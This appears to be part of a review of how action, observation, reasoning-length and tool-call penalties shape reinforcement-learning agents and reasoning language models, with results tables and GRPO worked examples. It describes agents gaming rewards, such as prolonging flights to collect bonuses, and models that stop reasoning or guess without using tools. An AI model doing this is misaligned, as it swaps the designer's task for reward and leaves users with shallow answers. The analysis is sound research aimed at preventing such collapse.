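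In the driving task, a car could accelerate or brake by any amount *a* between −1 and 1. The agent lost *K* + *a*² points whenever *a* wasn't zero, where *K* was a fixed penalty for acting at all. An ordinary controller chooses from the whole range and almost never picks exactly zero, so it keeps acting and loses at least *K* points at nearly every step. LICRA's second policy decides only whether to act, so it can easily learn to let the car coast.

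The second task was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land softly between two flags. The agent lost 5 points for each action. The table gives average final scores. SAC (soft actor-critic) is another standard training method.

| Method | Driving | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.24 | 49.77 |
| SAC | 0.37 | 61.20 |
| LICRA with PPO for both policies | 2.63 | 58.84 |
| LICRA with SAC deciding whether to act, PPO choosing the action | 1.75 | 98.03 |

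When Mguni and colleagues raised the penalty for acting in Lunar Lander to 10 or 20 points, PPO got worse during training, while both versions of LICRA still learned. LICRA also did best when acting carried no penalty, so part of its advantage does not come from how it handles the penalty.

In a simpler driving task, the road had three zones with different penalties for going too slowly. As the penalty for accelerating increased, the LICRA agent still accelerated, but only in the zones where going too slowly was penalized most.

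LICRA can also work under a cap on the number of actions. The agent observes how many actions it has left, and a large penalty replaces its reward if it exceeds the cap. Mguni and colleagues proved that a version of the method converges to the best policy under such a cap, but their experiment limited a car's fuel instead. The car used more fuel the harder it accelerated or braked, and running out brought a large penalty. Most of the other methods learned nothing. One designed for constraints matched LICRA in some runs but was less reliable. Mguni and colleagues think that low fuel made exploration difficult for the other methods, whereas LICRA could explore while coasting. The free option also gave the agent useful experience in the maze.

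### Paying to look

Observing can also carry a penalty. In *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021) let agents choose at each step whether to measure the result of their action. An agent that skipped the measurement received its previous one again, flagged as old.

In the Cartpole task, the pole starts upright and the agent earns 1 point for each step it stays up, to a maximum of 200. When each measurement deducts 0.3 points, an agent that measures at every step can score at most 140. The best agents typically scored about 170. They kept the pole up for all 200 steps and measured at every other step, losing 100 × 0.3 = 30 points.

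The agents measured just as often with penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 per measurement, so something other than the penalty was setting the limit. Bellinger and colleagues attribute this to the design, probably because the agent sees the same old measurement and flag whether it has gone one step or two without measuring. Unless it chooses at random, an agent that skips a measurement when it sees this input will also skip every later one and repeat the same action until the run ends. It can therefore go without measuring for one step or for the rest of the run, but not for any length of time in between. An agent with a recurrent network, which has memory, balanced the pole with only a few measurements per run, although its results varied more.

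In *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023) compared the older design with a new one, DMSOA. The new agent chooses an action and how many times to repeat it before measuring again, so it can't stop measuring altogether. Both agents received a bonus for each step without a measurement instead of a penalty for measuring. The table shows how often each agent measured. Acrobot is a two-part arm that has to swing its tip above a line.

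| Task | Steps measured, DMSOA | Steps measured, older design |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 44% | 73% |
| Acrobot | 69% | 49% |
| Lunar Lander | 39% | 75% |

DMSOA kept the pole up longer, swung the arm up sooner and landed more often than the older agent. On Acrobot, the older agent measured less but sometimes took much longer to finish, because it stopped measuring once it seemed to be on course. It did the same in the video game Pong, where it generally lost the point if it had misjudged the ball.

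On Lunar Lander, the older agent landed successfully less often but earned a slightly higher total reward, including bonuses. Bellinger and colleagues explain that it took longer to land. Each extra step in the air gave it another chance to collect a bonus, a mild form of task substitution. The always-positive rewards that Kostrikov and colleagues studied also gave agents a reason not to finish. A very large bonus could also lead an agent never to measure, even if it then failed the task.

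### A price ten times too high

Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, calculated how large a movement penalty can safely be. Three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, using as few moves as possible. They shared a reward of 10 points for finishing. Each run lasted at most 25 steps, so together they could make at most 75 moves.

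The rule is to keep the penalty per move below the finishing reward divided by the largest number of moves in any successful run. Every successful run then scores above zero, the score for standing still. Mountain Car's rewards have the same property. Ni and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.12 points, so even 75 moves would take only 9 points from the team's score.

When they raised the movement penalty to 1.2, the agents failed to finish the task more often. Ni and colleagues suggest that the penalty outweighed the reward for finishing, and the calculation supports this. At 1.2 points per move, finishing scores higher than standing still only if the whole team needs eight moves or fewer, so the penalty is too high for any starting position that requires more. The agents had already learned to cover the landmarks in earlier training without a movement penalty, so a lack of practice doesn't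 explain the failures. A penalty of 0.012 didn't reduce the number of moves.

The rule is cautious because it protects even the most heavily penalized successful run, so a somewhat higher penalty might also work. To apply it, the designer needs a policy that can already do the task. Ni and colleagues got one by first training the agents to finish as quickly as possible. This step is much like the diagnostic test, except that the designer does it before setting the penalty instead of after the agent has stopped acting.

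### Climate policies that some agents never tried

Some of the agents in *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* did nothing even though they could have borne the penalty for acting. Each simulated year, the agent could do nothing, make renewable energy cheaper, halve economic growth, or do both. It earned a reward for keeping the economy and atmosphere away from dangerous limits. Using one measure halved that year's reward, and using both cut it to a quarter.

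The inactive agents used A2C and PPO, two actor-critic methods, which train a policy directly with the help of a second network that estimates future reward. These agents never reached a sustainable economy, whereas a basic DQN agent reached one in 49% of its training runs and an improved version in 57%.

A follow-up, *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), found that DQN agents acted much the same for the first 50 years with and without the penalty. They used both measures about three quarters of the time and cheaper renewables alone for the rest. If each year is worth between half a point and one point, the penalty for those years totals 17 to 34 points. Without penalties, a run that ended in a sustainable economy earned 400 to 750 points, and one that ended in stagnation earned about 100. The early measures therefore gained far more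 points than the penalty took away, at least before discounting. The penalty mainly made agents use the measures less later on, after renewables had grown enough to take over without help.

The 2022 study's explanation, too little exploration, is plausible. Both methods gave the agent only a tiny bonus for varying its actions, and the author had tuned that bonus on the version without penalties, where less exploration gave higher scores. But no experiment tested whether a larger bonus would fix the problem. PPO's failure is better evidence of the penalty's effect than A2C's, because without penalties PPO had succeeded in 60% of runs and A2C in only 12%. Both methods also failed almost completely in a version with no penalties and a reward only at the end, so penalties were not the only possible cause of failure.

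Wolf and colleagues suggest two other reasons why DQN did better. First, DQN stores and reuses past experience, so it can learn from a lucky run many times, whereas A2C uses each experience once and PPO discards it after a short period. Second, PPO and A2C choose actions at random from a set of probabilities, so they struggle to settle on a single action such as doing nothing. The second reason can't explain the agents that did nothing every year, because they had settled on one action completely. Stored experience is a better explanation, but it is also untested. Bellinger and colleagues similarly found in their 2021 experiments that DQN was more robust than PPO to large penalties for measuring, and they too guessed that exploration was the reason.

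The default option made the lack of exploration more damaging in the climate model. A random default sometimes finds a treasure, and a coasting car keeps moving down the road, but doing nothing in the climate model usually led to stagnation or across a dangerous limit. An agent that deferred every year therefore never saw what early action could achieve. Ni and colleagues' agents had the opposite problem, since they could do the task but the penalty was too high.

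One experiment would be to start with the PPO agent that had learned to reach a sustainable economy without an action penalty, then phase the penalty in. If it kept acting under the full penalty, that would be strong evidence that the original penalized agent did nothing because it had never learned what the measures could achieve.

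## Language models penalised for long reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They have to decide how long to keep reasoning, and a penalty on length can lead them to stop too soon. They write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and developers call the tokens used for reasoning *reasoning tokens*.

Each token takes computing time, and reasoning models often write many more than they need. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, gave one model a word problem about how much more two friends had to earn to reach $200. It used 265 tokens, while a version they had trained to be brief answered correctly in 54. Long reasoning can also hurt accuracy. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), two models trained without a length penalty reasoned past their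 context window, the most text they could handle at once. Their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, then fell.

Many developers penalise long reasoning during training. A model then incurs the smallest penalty by answering straight away, which is justified inaction on "3 + 4" but a failure on a problem that it can solve only by working through it.

### How GRPO trains a model

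Most of the experiments use *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares a model's answers with one another. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16, and a program gives each one a reward. GRPO then converts the rewards into scores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its score is positive and less likely if its score is negative. It also limits how much one update can change the model. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

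GRPO also averages each answer's update over its tokens. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This bias can make a model wordier even when token use is not taken into account.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analysed a common reward that includes a length penalty:

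$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 - w \times \text{length} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

Here *w* is the penalty weight, in points per token. Under GRPO, lowering *w* when the model starts to cut corners often has no effect.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

Suppose a model writes four correct answers of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens. If each correct answer gets a reward of 1 minus 0.0001 per token, the rewards are 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92. Subtracting the average (0.95) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.022) gives scores of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

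With a weight 100 times smaller, the rewards are almost identical, but the standard deviation is also 100 times smaller. Dividing by it gives exactly the same four scores. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, derived this cancellation for any group in which every answer is correct, and *APR* (2026) describes it too. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so an extremely small weight does eventually lose its effect.)

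The weight matters again when one of the answers is wrong. If the 800-token answer is wrong and the weight is 0.0001, the three correct answers score +0.63, +0.58 and +0.53, and the wrong one scores −1.73. The gap between the 200-token and 600-token answers is 0.10, compared with 1.79 when all four are correct. The pressure to be brief is therefore nearly 19 times stronger on a problem that the model always gets right than on this one.

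Penalising length on easy problems seems reasonable, since a model can usually shorten its working there without making mistakes. But the penalty stays just as strong as the answers get shorter. Two correct answers of 10 and 11 tokens score +1 and −1, exactly as two answers of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens would. This keeps pushing the model strongly towards shorter answers until it starts making mistakes, and by then it may have learned a habit that it also applies to harder problems.

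Dividing by the standard deviation limits how large the scores can get. Two answers of unequal length always score +1 and −1, and no answer in a group of 16 can score above about 3.9. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) are therefore wrong to argue, in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, that the scores grow without limit as the lengths converge. The danger is that saving one token can count as much as saving thousands.

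Ling and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried GRPO. Answers shortened very quickly and training favoured brevity at the expense of accuracy, so they switched to RLOO, a similar method that compares each answer with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### When a quick guess earns more

A length penalty can also be too high in the ordinary sense. At a weight of 0.0001, a model that gets 50% of its answers right in 500 tokens each earns an average of

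$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.05) = 0.475.$$

A model that gets 90% right in 8,000 tokens earns

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.18.$$

The quick guesser gets a much higher reward than the careful model, so a designer who wanted the 90% has set the penalty weight too high. The careful model gets more reward only if the weight is below about 0.000058.

The right penalty weight is difficult to find because hard problems need longer answers. One model that Peng and colleagues tested used an average of 12,158 tokens on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. At a weight of 0.0001, a correct answer of that length would earn −0.22, less than a wrong answer. The same model used an average of 1,683 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where a correct answer of average length would still earn 0.83. Peng and colleagues call this problem the difficulty-penalty mismatch.

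They also identify a problem with the group average. Wrong answers earn zero and pull the average down, so a correct answer can lose points for its length even if it is no longer than the other correct ones. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, both are 4,000 tokens long, and the penalty weight is 0.0001 per token. Each correct answer would be 0.75 points above the group average without the penalty but only 0.45 points above it with the penalty.

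Peng and colleagues calculated this effect before the division by the standard deviation. In this example, the division removes the effect, and both correct answers score +1.73 with or without the penalty. The effect returns when the correct answers differ in length. If they have 1,000 and 7,000 tokens, they score +2.5 and +0.5. At a penalty weight of 0.00013, the longer one scores about −0.1, so training makes that correct answer less likely.

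This can also happen on easy problems. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the example of a group of 16 answers, 15 of them correct. The average score is so close to the maximum that correct answers may get negative scores if they are longer than average.

### Models that lost their reasoning

*Length collapse* is a sharp fall in reasoning length during training, with a loss of accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed two forms of it in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*. Under one penalty, the model's answers became much shorter while its reward kept rising, and under another, both length and reward fell, which they call training collapse.

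They tested two existing length rewards on several models. The cosine reward varies with length along part of a cosine curve. The Kimi reward, from the developers of the Kimi k1.5 model, compares each answer's length with the shortest and longest in its group. The table includes these tests along with those by Lee and colleagues and Peng and colleagues.

| Model | Training | Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
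|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Before GRPO | MATH-500 | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| | GRPO with length penalty | | 68.0% | 561 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Before further training | GSM8K | 86.9% | 1,700 |
| | GRPO with length penalty | | 77.2% | 224 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, no length reward | Average of five | 39.3% | 745 |
| | GRPO with cosine reward | | 33.7% | 463 |
| | GRPO with Kimi reward | | 35.9% | 423 |
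| Llama3.1-8B | GRPO, no length reward | Average of five | 15.9% | 697 |
| | GRPO with cosine reward | | 9.5% | 9 |
| | GRPO with Kimi reward | | 13.3% | 98 |

Nine tokens is barely enough to state an answer. One of the five benchmarks, a four-option multiple-choice science test called GPQA, inflates the Llama model's average. The collapsed model scored 25.8% on it, about what guessing would achieve. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell from 28.8% to 10.0%.

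Qwen2.5-7B sometimes answered correctly without any working. When asked to solve an inequality, the version trained with the cosine reward wrote only the final answer, which Wang and colleagues attribute to rote memorisation. Skipping the working is efficient if the model reliably gets the answer right, but its overall accuracy shows that it often didn't.

The cancellation explains DeepScaleR's results better than the difficulty-penalty mismatch does. The model lost 9.7 points on grade-school GSM8K, 3.6 on AIME and only 1.0 on MATH-500. Under the mismatch, a fixed penalty should do the most harm on hard problems, but the cancellation puts the most pressure on problems that the model nearly always solves.

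### Comparing the collapsed models with better ones

The experiment on Qwen3-1.7B provides enough detail for a rough version of the diagnostic test. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.3 times the length as a fraction of 8,192 tokens. Lee and colleagues report results at several points in training, so the same reward can be applied to each, using MATH-500 as a stand-in for the training problems:

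| Version of the model | Accuracy | Tokens | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 | 0.68 |
| After 400 steps | 86.8% | 3,279 | 0.75 |
| After 1,200 steps | 68.0% | 561 | 0.66 |
| Trained with their improved method | 88.4% | 2,134 | 0.81 |

The collapsed model gets less penalised reward than its improved earlier version, and slightly less than the model it started from. The penalty would have to be about 3.5 times as large for the collapsed model to match the improved one. By this estimate, the penalty was too small to make collapsing the better policy. This is a learning trap, because training went past a better policy and got stuck on a worse one.

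The trap differs from those in the pendulum and walking tasks because the language model could already solve the problems and had often done so. It didn't need to discover that reasoning leads to reward. Training followed GRPO's scores, which favored brevity much more strongly than the reward did.

This reward also penalised wrong answers for their length, which made the problem worse. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, so GRPO trains the model to give shorter wrong answers. Li and Shi's agents had the same problem when every attempt failed.

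The reward also covers only the problems used in training. Ling and colleagues trained on GSM8K alone and raised their penalty weight in steps. Between the two highest settings for their larger model, accuracy fell by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 9.6 on MATH-500 and 8.4 on the 2024 AIME. The reward didn't reflect the larger losses on the two harder tests because training included no such problems.

### Keeping the savings without the collapse

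One repair is to apply the length penalty only to correct answers, so that short answers are no longer rewarded when every answer in a group is wrong. Lee and colleagues tried this in two training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. One finished with 84.4% accuracy on MATH-500 and 2,255 tokens per answer, while the other fell to 59.6% and 591 tokens. The cancellation still occurs when every answer in a group is correct, so this repair removes only one of the two sources of collapse.

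Several methods deal with the cancellation more directly. *APR* leaves all-correct groups out of training. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* describes a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which makes updates noisier. Wei and colleagues calculate separate scores for correctness and length before combining them, so the weight on length keeps its intended effect. They also set a target length for each problem, based on the model's own correct answers, and penalise answers that are shorter or longer than the target.

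Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) limit the final scores in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* so that a correct answer always gets a positive score, however long it is, and a wrong one never does. They also find the point in each correct answer where the model first reaches the solution, and give less credit to repeated checking after that.

In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) capped the reward for shortening a correct answer, to prevent what they call "initial length collapse". Their 14-billion-parameter model's answers grew longer as its reward increased, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 72.3% to 74.0%. They did not report a run without the cap, so its contribution is uncertain. They also trained only on problems that a smaller model solved 25% to 62.5% of the time. A model with a 62.5% success rate gets all eight of eight attempts right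 only about 2% of the time, so this filter would itself have prevented many groups in which every answer was correct.

Other methods adjust the penalty to the difficulty of the problem. Peng and colleagues multiply it by the share of correct answers in the group, and compare each correct answer's length only with the lengths of other correct answers. Without the adjustment for difficulty, one of their models scored 21.9% on the 2025 AIME instead of 26.5%, a difference of about 1.4 of the test's 30 problems per attempt. Its accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed. GRPO-λ, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), penalises length only in the groups with the highest accuracy.

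Ling and colleagues built the adjustment into the shape of the reward. A correct answer earns

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\text{length}}},$$

where α sets the strength of the incentive. With α = 4, cutting an answer from 400 tokens to 200 gains 0.083 points, while cutting one from 10,000 to 5,000 gains only 0.017. A correct answer also always earns more than 1, so no amount of reasoning can make it worth less than a wrong one.

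Lee and colleagues' improved method gives a bonus for short correct answers and adjusts the weight on that bonus according to accuracy during training. It raises the weight by 2% at a time, but lowers it by 5% at a time if accuracy drops by two percentage points or more over 100 steps. However, the weight still cancels out in groups where every answer is correct, so lowering it can help only through groups that contain some wrong answers. Since a simpler reward worked in one run and failed in another, it would take several successful runs to show that this method reliably prevents collapse.

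### How much reasoning a model can lose

With safeguards like these, large savings can cost little accuracy:

| Method | Model size | Benchmark | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 7B | MATH-500 | 4,141 → 1,906 | 92.4% → 91.3% |
| Tan and colleagues | 7B | Average of four | 7,591 → 4,656 | 69.3% → 71.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | 1.7B | MATH-500 | 5,553 → 2,134 | 88.8% → 88.4% |
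| Peng and colleagues | 1.5B | Average of four | 4,522 → 3,095 | 72.5% → 72.2% |

Some of these figures make the penalty look better than it is. Tan and colleagues' model gained 1.8 points over the original, but ordinary GRPO without a length penalty gained 2.0, so the improvement probably came from training on the problems. In Lee and colleagues' results, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, which the average does not show. On the easiest level, their model used 79% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

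*Step-GRPO* (2026) compares a fixed length penalty with one that penalises only steps that are excessive relative to the rest of the group. Under the fixed penalty, accuracy fell from about 82% to 74% as answers got shorter. The relative penalty cut answers from about 9,000 to 4,000 tokens and left accuracy at about 82%.

Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, give an unusually clear sign that the size of a length penalty's weight may not matter. Their model reasons by feeding its internal state back into itself instead of writing words. They penalised length only when every answer in a group was correct, and rewarded longer reasoning when a group had both correct and wrong answers. In an all-correct group, the rewards for the shortest and longest answers differed by just 0.0001, yet one version of the model cut its reasoning tokens by 53% while its accuracy went from 49.7%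 to 50.1%. Another version cut them by 62% and lost 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

### Choosing whether to reason at all

Some models learn to skip reasoning on certain problems. After Ling and colleagues trained a model that had previously reasoned on every problem, it reasoned on 26 of 1,319 GSM8K problems, 162 of 500 MATH-500 problems and all 30 AIME problems. It had learned to reason mainly on the hard problems, even though the reward did not indicate which ones were hard.

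*Thinkless* (2025), by Fang, Ma and Wang, trains a model to begin each response with a special token that selects either a short answer or long reasoning. A correct short answer receives a slightly higher reward than a correct long one. With ordinary GRPO, the model settled almost entirely on one mode early in training.

GRPO's averaging over tokens helps explain this. The model chooses its mode with a single token, which receives 1/250 of the update in a 250-token answer but only 1/5,000 in a 5,000-token one. With equal scores, a short answer therefore changes the model's choice of mode 20 times as much as a long one. Fang and colleagues fixed the problem by weighting that token separately from the rest of the response. The trained model then cut its use of long reasoning by 50% to 90% on several benchmarks.

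*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the CoT trigger rate, the share of real user requests on which a model reasons at length. A low rate is not necessarily a sign of collapse, since most everyday requests may not need any reasoning. To detect a collapse, a developer would need to break the rate down by difficulty and check accuracy on the problems the model answered without reasoning.

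### Complaints about lazy models

A model can also skip reasoning when nothing penalises the length of its reasoning. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, found that models trained only on open-ended requests often answered with superficial reasoning or none. A second model graded the answers, and such graders tend to prefer longer ones, so the answers grew while the reasoning did not. The researchers added mathematics and science problems, and encouraged the model to reason more by penalising any answer that ran more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning before it.

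Complaints about deployed models are harder to interpret because users can't see how developers trained the models. In late 2023, many people complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, for example by writing only part of a program and leaving the rest to the user. OpenAI replied in December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the behaviour was not intentional. In January 2024 it released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said should leave fewer tasks unfinished. OpenAI has not documented using a length or effort penalty to train either version.

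When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, some users found its answers surprisingly weak. ChatGPT automatically sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed a fault in the system that chose between them. This case didn't involve a documented training penalty either. A user who gets a shallow answer can't tell whether the model has learned to avoid effort or the service has sent the question to a model that reasons less.

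The developers of Kimi k1.5, a released model, disclosed that they used a length penalty. Ning and colleagues note that training penalised the longer answers in each group. Wang and colleagues' results with the Kimi reward show that such a penalty can damage other models, but not that it made Kimi k1.5 lazy. To show that, researchers would have to test two versions of the model, differing only in the penalty, on the same problems.

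## Language-model agents penalised for using tools

A language model can waste effort on tools as well as on reasoning, by looking up facts it could state correctly without searching or by running unnecessary programs. To *call a tool*, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code. Separate software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues writing. Each call takes time, and some search services charge for every query.

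Models trained only to give correct answers tend to call tools too often, because an unnecessary call doesn't lower their reward. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang et al., 2026) describes a small model that learned to run Python or a search even for elementary arithmetic. Penalising calls to prevent this can cause *tool collapse*, in which the model stops making one or all kinds of tool call during training. It still answers every question, but guesses when it should have used a tool.

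### An early penalty on tool calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, introduced one of the first penalties for tool use, OTC (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization). They were concerned about cost, but they also feared that a model that relies on tools for every problem won't develop its own reasoning. They found that this problem was worse in larger models.

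OTC multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with the number of calls, *m*. One version uses

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi m}{2m + c}\right),$$

where *c* sets how quickly the factor falls. With *c* = 2, a correct answer earns 1 point with no calls, 0.71 with one, 0.50 with two and 0.38 with three.

When a question is hard, multiplying the reward by a penalty factor is less likely to make a model give up than subtracting a fixed penalty. Suppose a model never answers a question correctly on its own, but succeeds 5% of the time with one search. If each search subtracts 0.1 points, searching scores −0.05 on average, so the model does better by giving up and scoring zero. Under OTC, which multiplies, searching scores about 0.035, which is still better than giving up. Multiplying does much less to keep the model searching when it can guess the answer. A model that guesses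 correctly 70% of the time would need 99% accuracy with one search to earn the same reward.

Wang and colleagues tested OTC on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters that used search and code tools. OTC cut tool calls by up to 68.3% with comparable accuracy. The conference version of *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* adds that accuracy stayed comparable "especially for the larger models", which suggests that the smaller ones lost more accuracy.

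They also report that "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls, rose by up to 215.4%. This measure can't detect a collapse. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right with 100 calls has a productivity of 0.8. If it mostly stops looking things up and gets 60 right with 20 calls, its productivity rises to 3. Like the energy figures for pedestrians who never set off, productivity should be reported alongside the success rate.

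GRPO compares several attempts at the same question. The GRPO version of OTC estimates how many tool calls the question needs by taking the smallest number used in any correct attempt, and it gives less reward to attempts that used more. *CARE-PO* (2026) criticises this estimate because it drifts as the model changes. A lucky guess could also lower it. If two attempts guess blindly on a question with four options, there is a 44% chance that at least one is right. The estimate then drops to zero calls, and every attempt that looked up the answer gets less reward. OTC can also carry the lowest count into later rounds of training, so one lucky guess could lower the estimate permanently.

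As with length penalties, lowering the weight on a tool penalty has little effect under GRPO when every attempt at a question is correct. *Act Wisely* (2026) instead trains for accuracy and tool efficiency as separate objectives. In its tests, performance rose and then fell as the weight on efficiency increased, and was best at 0.15.

### When guessing beats looking

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*, worked out when a tool penalty makes guessing the better choice. Their agent, ActiveForager, answers questions about live video. It starts with only the four most recent frames, usually at low resolution. It can answer immediately, zoom in, recall an earlier part of the video or wait for more frames. Its reward falls as it uses more visual data. Blurry frames are often enough for a good guess at a multiple-choice question,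 so the agent may have little to gain by looking more closely.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses η points. An agent that is right with probability *p* earns an average of

$$p - \eta(1-p) = (1+\eta)p - \eta.$$

If using the tool raises the agent's accuracy from *p*<sub>guess</sub> to *p*<sub>tool</sub> and costs *c* points after weighting, guessing scores higher when

$$p_{\text{tool}} - p_{\text{guess}} < \frac{c}{1+\eta}.$$

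Take an agent that is right 70% of the time by guessing and 78% of the time with the tool, at a weighted cost of 0.1:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score for guessing | Score with the tool | Accuracy gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 10 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 6.7 percentage points |

Correcting a wrong answer gains 1 point when errors carry no penalty, and 1.5 points when each error loses half a point. The tool's gain of 8 points is too small to justify using it in the first case but large enough in the second.

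A penalty for errors gives these agents a reason to use their tools, because they have to answer and looking things up can reduce the risk of being wrong. The crash penalty, by contrast, could keep Knox and colleagues' cars parked, because a parked car can't crash. If the agents could decline to answer for zero points, a large penalty for errors might similarly teach them to decline.

The example compares always using the tool with never using it, but an agent can often score higher than both by using it selectively. Suppose the tool makes no difference on 80 of 100 questions, where the agent is right 80% of the time either way, and raises accuracy from 30% to 70% on the other 20. Overall accuracy is still 70% without the tool and 78% with it. With no penalty for errors, an agent that uses the tool only on those 20 questions scores 0.78 − 0.02 = 0.76, compared with 0.70 for never using it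 and 0.68 for always using it.

But an agent that can't yet tell the two kinds of question apart may never learn to use the tool selectively. Using the tool loses 0.1 points on each of the 80 questions and gains 0.3 on each of the 20, for an average loss of 0.02. Training therefore makes tool calls rarer on all 100. Once the agent uses the tool in only one attempt in 1,000, about 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no tool call, so GRPO has no tool-using attempt to compare with the guesses. This is a learning trap, because using the tool on only the 20 questions would still score higher.

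### A video agent that stopped zooming

Li and colleagues added a reward for useful evidence to keep the agent using its tools. A frozen copy of the model measures how likely the correct answer is before and after the agent gathers evidence. The agent earns a bonus only if the likelihood rises, its final answer is correct, and its stated reason fits the tool it chose. If a one-token answer goes from 30% to 60% likely, the bonus is about 0.45 points, while the penalty for visual data is at most 0.03.

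They then trained matching agents without this bonus, starting from two models. The table gives results on OVO-Bench, a set of 1,640 questions about streaming video.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom rate before any agent training | 0.06% | 25.61% |
| Zoom rate, trained without the bonus | 0.00% | 15.06% |
| Zoom rate, trained with the bonus | 12.26% | 25.79% |
| Overall accuracy, trained without the bonus | 57.83% | 62.31% |
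| Overall accuracy, trained with the bonus | 62.57% | 67.85% |

Without the bonus, the older model, Qwen2.5-VL, stopped zooming, but the newer one, Qwen3-VL, continued. Qwen2.5-VL had zoomed on only 0.06% of questions to begin with, which is a single question. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL's developers had trained it to crop and zoom before release, while Qwen2.5-VL had no explicit training with this tool. A model that already zooms often will produce more attempts that show when zooming helps. But the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that earlier practice made the difference.

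It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning removed the habit of zooming or the habit never formed. Both models had first learned from examples of tool use, but Li and colleagues don't report how often they zoomed at that point. The older model's accuracy was then 59.12%, and further training without the bonus lowered it to 57.83%.

Both versions of each agent kept the penalty for visual data, so comparing them shows only the effect of the bonus. To find out whether the penalty caused the collapse, researchers would have to train another version with neither the penalty nor the bonus. The penalty was small. Each wrong answer lost 0.5 points, so the most heavily penalised tool use had to raise accuracy by only 2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

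The diagnostic test suggests that zooming disappeared because of a learning trap. On OVO-Bench, used here as a stand-in for the training questions, the version of the older model that zooms is 4.74 percentage points more accurate than the version that never does, which is worth about 0.07 points per question. It uses some tool on 51% of questions, so the penalty takes away at most 0.015 points per question on average. The zooming version would therefore score higher even without the bonus, under the same reward that was used to train the version that never zooms.

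An agent that guesses when it should look at the video is an example of task substitution. It always gives an answer, but it chooses the most likely option given a blurry picture, when the designer wanted an answer based on what happens in the video.

Agents can also be right to skip a tool. When Li and colleagues gave the agents high-resolution frames from the start, zooming fell to 0.43% of questions for the older model and 4.08% for the newer one. The detail was already visible, so not zooming was mostly justified. The bonus may even encourage some unnecessary looking. If evidence raises the likelihood of a one-token answer from 90% to 99%, the agent gains about 0.06 points, twice the largest possible penalty.

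A bonus for only one tool can make an agent stop using the others. Li and colleagues show that if only recalling earlier footage earns extra reward, training favours it over zooming and waiting unless one of those has a large enough advantage in accuracy or cost. The agent would keep gathering evidence, but only by recalling footage, so the total number of tool calls would not reveal this form of collapse.

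### Losing tool use without a penalty

Tool use can also collapse when calls carry no penalty. In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long videos. The model begins with an overview of up to 64 frames and can request closer looks at several segments at once. After learning from examples, it made 2.50 requests per attempt. Under ordinary GRPO, requests fell to almost zero within seven training steps.

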